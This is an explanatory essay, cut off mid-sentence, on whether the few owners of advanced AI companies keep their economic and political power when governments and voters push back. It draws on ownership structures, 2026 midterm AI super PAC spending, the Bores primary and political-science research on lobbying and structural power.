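# Do concentrated owners of AI systems keep their power when governments and public opinion push back?

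## Who owns advanced AI, and what it would mean to lose power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in late 2026 consists mainly of large general models, which learn from vast amounts of text, images and code and can then write, converse, program and carry out long tasks. Very few organisations can afford the compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) needed to make and run one. The owners of advanced AI are the people and firms with controlling rights over the leading models, the data centres that run them, or the chips inside.

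Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, who both warn that a few technology companies hold too much economic and political power. It also quotes a question from the *Economist*: "Five men control AI. Who controls them?" Possible answers include voters, regulators, courts, protesters and governments willing to use force. To judge whether any of them can control the owners, we first need to know what the owners have and what somebody could take from them.

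### From chips to chatbots

Nvidia, a Californian company, is the largest seller of AI chips. It designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings* reports a net profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter, more than half of revenue.

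A small group of buyers takes most of this output. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing, $60.1 billion of the quarter's data-centre revenue came from "hyperscale" customers, the cloud and internet companies with the most computing infrastructure. These companies, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best known, accounted for 56% of the total. If the pace holds, they will pay Nvidia about $240 billion a year. Their total capital spending will be higher, because it also covers land, buildings, power supplies and chips from other makers. The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and from industrial and business customers. Nvidia is also moving down the supply chain and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known public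 library of downloadable models.

The main American companies that build the models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI firm xAI in February 2026. OpenAI, which remains private, first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In early November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Journal du Net reported in *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). Anthropic went public two weeks later, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion worth (Anthropic, 2026). The offer price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The first trades valued it at $2.01 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026).

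Applications, the products people use, are at the end of the chain, and the model's developer often owns them too. OpenAI's finance chief says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Only about 100 million of them pay, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, and in the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic is unprofitable too. A government could put pressure on Nvidia by threatening its enormous profits, but OpenAI has no profits yet and depends on investors' money. A government that frightened those investors could hurt OpenAI badly without reducing its sales.

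The AI industry is less divided than it looks when drawn as a chain, because the companies own pieces of one another. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Nvidia was also set to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale alongside the public one, in which Google and Microsoft took part. The German article *Google und Nvidia besitzen SpaceX-Aktien für 103 Milliarden Dollar* values the SpaceX shares held by Google's parent, Alphabet, at $83.7 billion at the end of September, and Nvidia's at $19.7 billion. A rule that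 damages one of these firms therefore costs several of the others money, which gives rivals a reason to oppose it together.

### Owning shares and making decisions

A share is a claim on a company's profits and usually carries a vote on how to run it. A company can separate the two, but Nvidia always gave each share one vote. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, was its largest individual shareholder, with about 3.58% of the shares and therefore of the votes. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each had more than 7%. As Quiroz-Gutierrez explains in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (2026), a founder with those holdings could not choose the directors alone. In November 2026 the board opened an investigation into Huang and into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, and Huang resigned.

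Mark Zuckerberg owns only 13.4% of Meta, the parent of Facebook, but controls about 60% of the vote because he holds shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk has an even larger share of the vote at SpaceX. NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* reports that he holds 42% of the equity and 82% of the votes, while IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* puts his share of the votes at 85%. Some of those votes come from stock awards whose conditions Musk has not yet met.

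Anthropic has a more unusual arrangement, in which a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes. That share belongs to a company the seven co-founders own together. It brings no claim on profits, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes in total. A trust with five seats for independent trustees holds the single Class T share, and the trustees elect a majority of the board. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A but almost no votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes two limits on the founders' control. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders'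 votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have been left in the founders' company for 90 days.

Each founder's stake is comparatively small, about 3.2% of Class A shares after the sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A pension fund or government that bought every Class A share on the market would still lose almost any vote on which the founders agreed. Many other companies also have more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 did, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

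A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, ultimately controls OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the operating company as of October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft held at the time. Both percentages predate the huge share sales of 2026. But the Foundation alone appoints the operating company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. There is room to doubt how independent this check is, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they appoint, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

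### Kinds of power

The power described so far is economic, meaning the ability to hire, build, buy, or refuse to sell. Political power is the ability to make rules for a territory and enforce them. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from organising production and trade, military power from organised violence, and political power from running a state. People can often use one kind of power to gain another, but the amount they gain usually varies, and a billionaire who funds a political candidate may gain little if the candidate loses.

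AI owners' greatest power is economic. They also have considerable ideological influence: one company's chatbot has over a billion weekly users, and Musk owns the social network X. States keep nearly all the armed force and the right to make law. Owners try to turn money into political power, for instance through Leading the Future, a campaign fund that Brookings says began with $140 million.

Political change can also reduce the wealth of an AI company's owners. When Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, SpaceX's shares fell 3.8% the next day and more than 9% the day after, as investors weighed the prospects for new data centres and for Musk's plan to merge the company with Tesla. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Tumbles 9%* reports that quarterly revenue had just risen 161%. Congress had not passed anything, so the fall reflects what investors feared the government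 would do, and they may be wrong.

Political scientists also distinguish legal (*de jure*) power from actual (*de facto*) power, a distinction that applies across Mann's four sources. Legal power rests on formal rules such as votes, offices and statutes, while actual power rests on money, organisation or force, whatever the rules provide. A legislature may have the legal right to order a developer to withdraw a model, but it has the actual power only if its officials can find out where the model is running, courts act soon enough for the order to matter, and ministers will bear the anger of the businesses that depend on it.

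Owners also hold both kinds of power, and people tend to overlook how much of it is legal. Anthropic's Class F share outweighs all the public's shares because company law allows it and courts will enforce it. OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes give that promise some backing against impatient shareholders but none against a government, because the votes depend on the government's law.

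### Four things an owner can lose

"Losing power" is too vague to test. An owner can lose four separate things:

- **Freedom of conduct.** The owner must do something, or stop doing something, against its own preference.
- **Profit.** The business earns lastingly less than it would have. A fine counts in proportion to earnings.
- **Control of the company.** Somebody else now chooses the directors or gives the orders.
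- **Political influence.** Officials and candidates no longer need the owner's money, advice or goodwill as much as they did.

A constraint is binding if it makes an owner act differently than they otherwise would have. This can be hard to judge, because a company that drops a product the week after a new law takes effect may have been planning to drop it anyway.

Suppose a company makes $40 billion a year in profit and its founder holds 60% of the votes. A regulator finds that the company's chatbot steers users towards the company's own shopping service, fines it $400 million and orders it to stop. The company pays and changes the chatbot. Users may be better off, but for practical purposes the company has lost only some freedom of conduct. The fine is less than four days' profit, and if sales hold up, next year's earnings will be about what they would have been anyway. The founder still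 picks the board, and the company still employs its lobbyists, who may already be working on the next version of the rule.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that an actor can lose control at a lower, less crucial level while keeping it at a higher one. In this case, the invented company can no longer reach one small goal by one particular route, but it still sets its goals.

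The four losses are not ranked by severity, though. Huang lost all control of Nvidia, but resigning did not take away the shares, and Nvidia's profit for the quarter had doubled. A tax could do the opposite, taking much of an owner's profit while leaving the same person in charge. Huang's case also shows that an owner can lose control without a regulator ordering it.

### Two opposed answers

On one view, states have always been able to subdue private owners once they decided to, but a government may not want to act, or may want to only after the damage is done. Companies exist because states register them, and police and courts protect their property. The English East India Company had its own army and governed much of India, and the British Crown still took over its territories in 1858. AI owners have no army, and their most valuable equipment sits in enormous buildings that cannot move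 and that depend on the local power grid. However, the Crown took over only after a major rebellion, when the East India Company had already ruled Bengal for about a century.

The rival view is that owners this wealthy can buy the state's cooperation or act faster than it can respond. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a study by a careers-advice organisation that focuses on global risks, argues that economic forces could make a few actors rich enough to easily influence existing institutions or bypass them. If AI advances fast enough, a great deal can change between elections. Automation might also weaken a government's financial reasons to care about its citizens. 80,000 Hours presents these as risks, and acknowledges that powerful people outside the AI industry will fight to keep their positions, that competition may spread the technology widely, and that no company yet earns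 as much as 1% of world output. The experts it consulted disagree about whether wealth, outright seizure of institutions or public confusion is the greatest danger. For the argument to hold, owners would only have to keep a government from acting until the drawbacks of acting were too great, without having to defeat it in open conflict.

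## How owners turn wealth into political influence

Any hold that the owners of advanced AI have over a government must come mainly from money. Giving citizens more legal power may not weaken the influence of that money. In the economic model in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008), a small elite responds to democracy by spending more on politics, and under some conditions it spends just enough to cancel what the citizens gained.

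### Spending against a democratic advantage

The model has an elite of M members and a far larger group of citizens. In each period, the group with more power sets the economic rules and decides whether the next period will be democratic. Each member of the elite chooses an amount, θ, to spend on gaining actual power through means such as lobbying, bribery, taking over a political party or hiring gunmen. Each unit of spending yields φ units of power, so if all members spend the same amount, the elite has φMθ in total.

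Citizens' power has a random part, ω, because a large crowd organises better in some years than in others. In a democracy, they also have a fixed amount of legal power, η. Citizens could spend money too, but in equilibrium they spend nothing, because no single citizen gains enough from better rules to make a donation worthwhile.

A member of the elite goes on spending until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. The cost is 1. The benefit is the amount by which that unit raises the elite's chance of winning, multiplied by what the member gets from a win. Write f for the density of ω, which measures how much an extra unit of power adds to the chance of winning. Write ΔR for the income that favourable rules bring this period, and βΔV for the discounted value of starting the next period without democracy. Without democracy (N), the condition is

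φ · f(φMθ(N)) · (ΔR + βΔV) = 1

and with democracy (D) it is

φ · f(φMθ(D) − η) · (ΔR + βΔV) = 1.

The prize in the last bracket is the same in both lines, because a win brings the same rules today and the same political system tomorrow wherever the elite starts from. So f must have the same value in both lines too. The paper assumes that f rises to a single peak and then falls, and an owner will stop spending only on the falling side, since on the rising side the next unit is always worth more than the last. On the falling side, f takes each value only once. It follows that φMθ(D) − η = φMθ(N), or

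θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φM).

Suppose there are ten owners, each unit of money buys one unit of power, and the prize is worth 100 to each owner. Without democracy, each owner spends 2, for a total of 20, which gives them an 80% chance of winning. One more unit would then raise that chance by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to the owner who spends it. Because that only equals the cost, no owner spends more.

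If the citizens have a democratic advantage of 5, the same 20 units put the owners only 15 ahead. At that point, an extra unit might raise their chance of winning by 1.4 percentage points and so be worth 1.4 units. The owners therefore spend more, until each is spending 2.5 units, half a unit more than before. Their total is then 25, which puts them 20 ahead again after subtracting the citizens' advantage, and their chance of winning returns to 80%.

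In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a smaller elite is more likely to rule because each member receives a larger share of the gains. This matters for AI, which has very few owners. A larger η can also raise the elite's chance of ruling, since it makes democracy worse for the elite and gives them more reason to prevent it. Their main historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Freed slaves gained the vote, but the planters used disenfranchisement, intimidation and lynching to keep a system of large plantations and cheap labour for almost another century.

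### Where the offset breaks down

The paper describes full cancellation as a special case. It occurs only if money buys as much power under democracy as without it. If money buys less power in a democracy (a lower φ), for instance because the law protects parties from capture, the elite regains only part of the power it lost. The same happens if each further unit of influence costs more than the one before. The paper has no legal limit on spending, but the example can include one. If the law lets each owner spend at most 2.2, the ten of them reach 22, their lead shrinks to 17, and their chance of winning falls below 80%.

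The democratic advantage can also be too large for any owner to fight alone. Suppose the citizens' power can never fall more than 10 below its usual level, and η is 120. An owner acting alone would have to spend more than 110 to have any chance at a prize worth 100, so an owner who expects no help spends nothing, and democracy is safe. (Acemoglu and Robinson's condition is looser. It requires only that η exceed 10 in this example, because they check whether a small first payment is worthwhile.) But ten owners who trusted one another to pay could still recover their old lead for 14 each. Whether democracy holds may therefore depend on how much the owners expect each other to spend.

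Citizens who organise well can win in any given year. Timing matters, though, because the elite chooses its spending before it learns ω. If owners see a stronger public movement coming, they can budget for it as they do for η. A surge of anger after they have set their budgets does more damage to their power.

Finally, the model assumes that all members of the elite want the same thing. Suppose instead that six of the ten owners each spend 2.5 units to block a rule and the other four each spend 2.5 to get it adopted. The other four owners' 10 units and the citizens' 5 would then equal the first group's 15.

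### What AI owners spent in 2026

The 2026 elections to the US Congress allow a rough test. New state laws on AI and a hostile public threatened the owners with something like an increase in η, though no country switched political systems. US law also puts almost no limit on what the owners can spend in response. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies and rich individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without formally coordinating with them. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that can hide their donors, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance law.

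Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, began in August 2025. It supports a single, light set of national rules in place of state laws. According to the Rim Country Gazette, its biggest backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. OpenAI says the company itself has no part in the network.

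The headline figure of $140 million includes pledges. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) cites an official filing in which the main committee reported receipts of $75.98 million up to October 14. The committee transferred $47 million of that to other committees, so adding the transfer to those committees' spending would count the same money twice.

Its rival, Public First, supports stricter oversight and the right of states to legislate. Anthropic gave $40 million to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action. That is half of the $80 million the nonprofit raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections.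 This condition may matter less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and put more of its other donors' money into campaigns. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's final spending at more than $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Public First, which wanted regulation, therefore probably spent more, which suggests that the industry was not united in spending to avoid rules.

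Meta spent separately, mainly on state politics, where most American AI law comes from, and planned $20 million for a Californian super PAC and $45 million for its American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Another group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend at least $100 million on candidates who would carry out President Trump's AI programme. Futurism reports that Trump's circle considered Leading the Future insufficiently loyal, so the opponents of state regulation were themselves divided.

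Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of that went into a losing Senate campaign in Texas. Musk has many interests besides AI, so it is unclear how much of his spending was related to AI.

These amounts are small for the owners. In its latest quarter, Nvidia made enough profit about every four hours to cover both AI networks' spending. If owners limited their spending, it was because they doubted that more money would gain them much.

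### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had once worked for the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act. The act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. When the governor signed it in December 2025, Bores was already running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was giving up his seat. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's primary on June 23, 2026, was almost certain to win in November.

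Leading the Future made Bores its first big target. An early advertisement attacked laws like the RAISE Act for creating a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*. The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $8.3 million against Bores, while Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC tied to Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him. A third group, set up by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million more on his side. Just before the vote, WKAR judged that all the advertising had mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field.

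Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays figures from the broadcaster CNBC. Leading the Future had spent $8.3 million and removed the law's author from the race, but Lasher also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the same law, supports a temporary national halt to data-centre construction, and promised in his victory speech not to take cues from the companies that had intervened.

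Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political spending, told WKAR before the vote that one junior member of Congress would make little difference, and that the groups spending on Bores's race wanted to send a message to other candidates. A politician who saw what happened to Bores might decide to leave AI alone. This motive is plausible but hard to check, because candidates who keep quiet seldom explain why.

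The visible reactions to the spending worked against the donors. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, announced in October that he would stop donating. Bores told reporters that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

The race is also the clearest case of AI owners working against each other. People tied to OpenAI and people tied to Anthropic funded opposing sides, and the side with more of their money lost. The margin was four points, so the attacks may have decided the result, or Lasher may simply have been the stronger candidate. One election isn't enough to tell which.

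The owners' division may not extend to measures that threaten their wealth or control. Public First and Leading the Future disagree about safety rules and whether states should make them, but both promote AI. A safety standard costs little to a company that already meets it. Nothing in the Bores race suggests Anthropic would fund a campaign to tax AI profits heavily or take away founders' votes, and the companies' stakes in one another might well unite them against either proposal.

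### Primaries and safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. By late October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge, who analysed official records for the same outlet, found that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

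The campaign-finance experts Sledge interviewed believe the industry retreated because it had learned how unpopular it was. The timing fits, and Leading the Future still had $34 million, so it had not run out of money. But the explanation comes from outsiders and rivals, and it does not fit CNBC's figures well. By October 20, the groups that favour stronger safeguards, a popular cause, had spent $32.1 million on primaries and $6.9 million on the general election. Primaries made up 82% of their spending, compared with roughly 76% of Leading the Future's. If fear of voters were the whole reason for the retreat, the groups with the popular cause should have spent a smaller share on primaries than Leading the Future did.

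A simpler reason is that money has more effect in a primary. Voters choosing among several Democrats can't rely on the party label and may know little about any of them. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reports that the two parties' main super PACs, the only groups with comparable budgets, rarely spend heavily in primaries. Leading the Future itself saw primaries as the better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

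The network had little reason to change its mind after the general election. Its largest late spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Graham, much of it after Sledge's count, and Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. Most of the money in those races came from crypto, whose super PAC spent $64 million against one candidate in Ohio. It was also a bad year for Republicans generally, so the losses are stronger evidence about the limits of money than about AI.

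Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more effective than it was, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Donors may still have good reason to support a candidate who is sure to win, since that candidate will be in office and may remember the help. Sledge suggests the aim may have been to gain a few allies who can stop a bill, which takes fewer people than passing one.

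Politicians who receive this support do not always take their donors' side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Most of the advertisements never mentioned AI, so they had not committed him to a position on it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) covers more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future supported both a Democrat in Utah, whom one advertisement praised for having "fought back against MAGA" (Trump's movement), and a Republican in Texas, whom another called a "MAGA warrior".

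Voters would have had trouble tracing how Leading the Future spent its money. Its two main arms sent $38.7 million through two newly created Delaware companies, which then paid for advertising, consulting and other services. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May, arguing that the law requires the committees to name the firms that do the work. The network says its methods are legal. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) explains that the Federal Election Commission has too few members in office to act on the complaint. As a result, no one can currently enforce the public's legal right to know how super PACs spend their money.

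### What political money buys

Political scientists have studied these questions for decades, mostly in industries other than AI, and have found smaller effects than donors or reformers tend to assume. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a random subset of voters. Its best estimate of the effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. It did find effects in primaries and ballot measure votes, where party labels give less guidance. The AI networks' preference for primaries is consistent with these findings.

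Contributions to sitting politicians seem to change few legislative votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In about three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect on how members of Congress voted, or had the opposite of the expected effect. They also asked why companies gave so little if contributions could buy policy, considering how much government decisions are worth to them. The same question applies to AI, since the two AI networks' spending was less than 1% of the more than $16 billion raised for the 2026 elections.

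Access is easier to buy. In another experiment (Kalla and Broockman, 2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others.

Lobbying starts with meetings, which don't guarantee votes, and continues after the election. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet spent $50.9 million on lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the reform group Issue One cited by WKAR. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $1.02 million.

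Lobbying can pay very well on narrow questions that few voters follow. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied companies that lobbied for a temporary tax break on foreign profits in 2004, and calculated a return of $220 for every dollar spent. That figure comes from a successful campaign, so it doesn't show the average return on lobbying.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington over several years. The side with more money had only a slight advantage. On most issues policy stayed the same, so the defenders of existing policy usually won.

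Existing federal policy is already close to what most AI owners want, so they mainly need Congress to do nothing. This favours them, because a bill has to pass both houses and survive a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation could not pass without those 60 votes. However, many owners also want a national law that overrides state laws, and it faces the same obstacles.

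Politicians weigh donors' money against the risk of losing votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of alienating voters than of pro-AI spending. Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group and has an interest in saying so. If the claim is right, the owners will need a means of influence that doesn't depend on winning elections.

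### Influence without lobbying

*The Market as Prison* (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, describes how control over investment gives business owners political influence. In a market economy, private businesses decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Governments can encourage them but can't normally command them. When a new tax or regulation makes an investment less profitable, some businesses invest less. People lose their jobs and blame the politicians in office. Politicians expect this, so they soften the proposal or never make it.

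Political scientists call this structural power, and it doesn't require bribes or even threats. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment for reform is automatic, and because it can keep some ideas from ever reaching a vote. Structural power is difficult to measure because, unlike lobbying, it leaves almost no trace, and researchers can't count the bills that nobody wrote.

AI investment has become large enough to give its owners political influence. The five biggest builders of data centres expected to spend more than $560 billion in 2026, according to a projection reported by Rim Country Gazette. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. In November 2025, while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI,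 Trump's AI adviser David Sacks warned on X that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that the country could not afford to go backwards. Trump applied the same reasoning to towns in 2026, writing that the only reason to refuse data centres was a wish to be "backwards and poor".

There are reasons to discount the warning. Furman's 92% figure doesn't subtract imports, and much of the money is spent on chips made in Taiwan, so AI's net contribution to American growth is smaller. Overbuilding might also cause a slump even if Congress spared the companies from regulation, so a government that gave up a safety law to keep the boom going could lose the boom anyway.

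An owner also cannot take away a data centre that already exists. It can only threaten not to build the next one, and rivals may be glad to build that one instead. Most large owners believe they are in a race, which makes a threat not to invest less credible.

Structural power also depends on which level of government makes policy. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that it was strongest in the United States when the states made social policy, because a business could move to a neighboring state. It weakened in the 1930s, when the Depression discredited business and the federal government took over much of that policy. An AI company choosing a site can get Ohio and Texas to compete for it more easily than it can leave the United States.

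Lindblom's politicians hold back from restricting companies because voters punish them for lost investment. Even at state level, this depends on voters wanting the investment. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, welcomed a $40 billion Google project in November 2025 and called the state the centre of AI development. Less than a year later, with an election approaching, he ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the grid and proposed to repeal their tax incentives. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, was "all in on AI" after an Amazon investment but later restricted new sites. Both governors apparently feared that voters would punish them for attracting investment.

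### Who would pay for a crash

The same dependence could become much stronger in a crisis. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the federal government might "backstop" the loans that pay for AI chips, so that taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if the borrowers failed. Friar withdrew the remark within hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

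On October 29, 2026, progressive members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution declaring that the government should not rescue AI companies if the boom collapses. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that no bailout was under consideration and that the resolution was a warning. Its supporters want to rule out a rescue before it becomes harder to refuse one. If investors expect a rescue, they will lend more freely to risky projects, and the owners will keep the profits from the boom while the public bears part of the losses.

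A promise by Congress to let companies fail probably wouldn't hold. One Congress can't bind the next, and the promise is easiest to make when none of the companies is failing. On September 29, 2008, during the financial crisis, the House voted down a deeply unpopular $700 billion rescue of the banks. The Dow Jones share index fell 777 points that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version of the rescue. Bankers had lobbied for it, but the fall in share prices probably changed more minds than their lobbying did.

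The failure of an AI developer would harm the public less directly than the failure of a large bank, which can leave people unable to withdraw their savings or pay their bills. The developer's shareholders would lose the most, and another company could buy its models and data centres. The danger to everyone else would come through lenders and the pension funds that hold shares, so it depends on how much the industry has borrowed and from whom.

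A government can rescue a company without protecting its owners. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, it pushed out the chief executive, took about 61% of the shares and left the old shareholders with almost nothing. The 2008 bank rescue left most chief executives in place. Both industries had enough structural power to get public money, but only the bankers generally kept control of their companies.

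## How public opinion becomes law

Owners' money competes with what voters want, and most American voters want more rules on AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July 2026 thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. A majority like that can last for years without any owner having to change anything, because public opinion leads to binding constraints only if several other things happen.

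First, enough of the people who worry about AI must care about it when they vote. Political scientists call the attention voters pay to an issue, compared with others, its salience. A candidate then has to believe the issue will win votes, and has to win the election. Somebody must write a bill and get it through two chambers and past a governor or president. Officials must then enforce the law against companies that know far more about their models than the officials do.

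Each step between public opinion and an enforced law can fail. Worried voters may choose a candidate for other reasons, and a candidate who wins on the issue may find no majority for a bill. Legislators may pass the bill after removing the parts that would have hurt AI owners, and a prosecutor may lack the evidence or staff to enforce what remains. In 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, polls found about 90% support for wider background checks on gun buyers. The proposal failed in the Senate because it got 54 votes and needed 60.

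### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business wins most reliably when voters are not watching. The book compares French, German, Japanese and Dutch rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers care a great deal about these rules because they may lose their jobs after a takeover, but few voters follow the issue.

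A politician gains no votes by mastering the details of such a subject. Managers already know the details and employ experts to explain them, so ministers tend to defer to managers and may let them draft the rules in small working groups. Journalists rely on the same experts. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the takeover rules they wanted, and he attributes this more to their lobbying capacity and politicians' deference than to campaign donations.

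Once the public is watching, politicians have a reason to take sides and to look for other experts. Managers had more trouble over executive pay, which angers voters, than over takeover law. Business can still win a public fight, but it has to beat parties that expect to gain votes by opposing it.

It is hard to be sure that public attention causes businesses to lose. Newspapers cover a subject more when politicians are already fighting over it, so businesses may sometimes have been losing before the public noticed.

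Some parts of AI policy attract much more public attention than others. Many people will turn up to argue about a data centre near their homes. Far fewer, even among those who tell pollsters they want regulation, will follow whether a developer must hire an outside auditor or how many days it has to report an accident.

### Whose opinions predict policy

The government may also respond to some people's opinions more than others'. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, using the latter to represent economic elites. They also scored the positions of powerful interest groups and checked whether the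 government made the change within four years.

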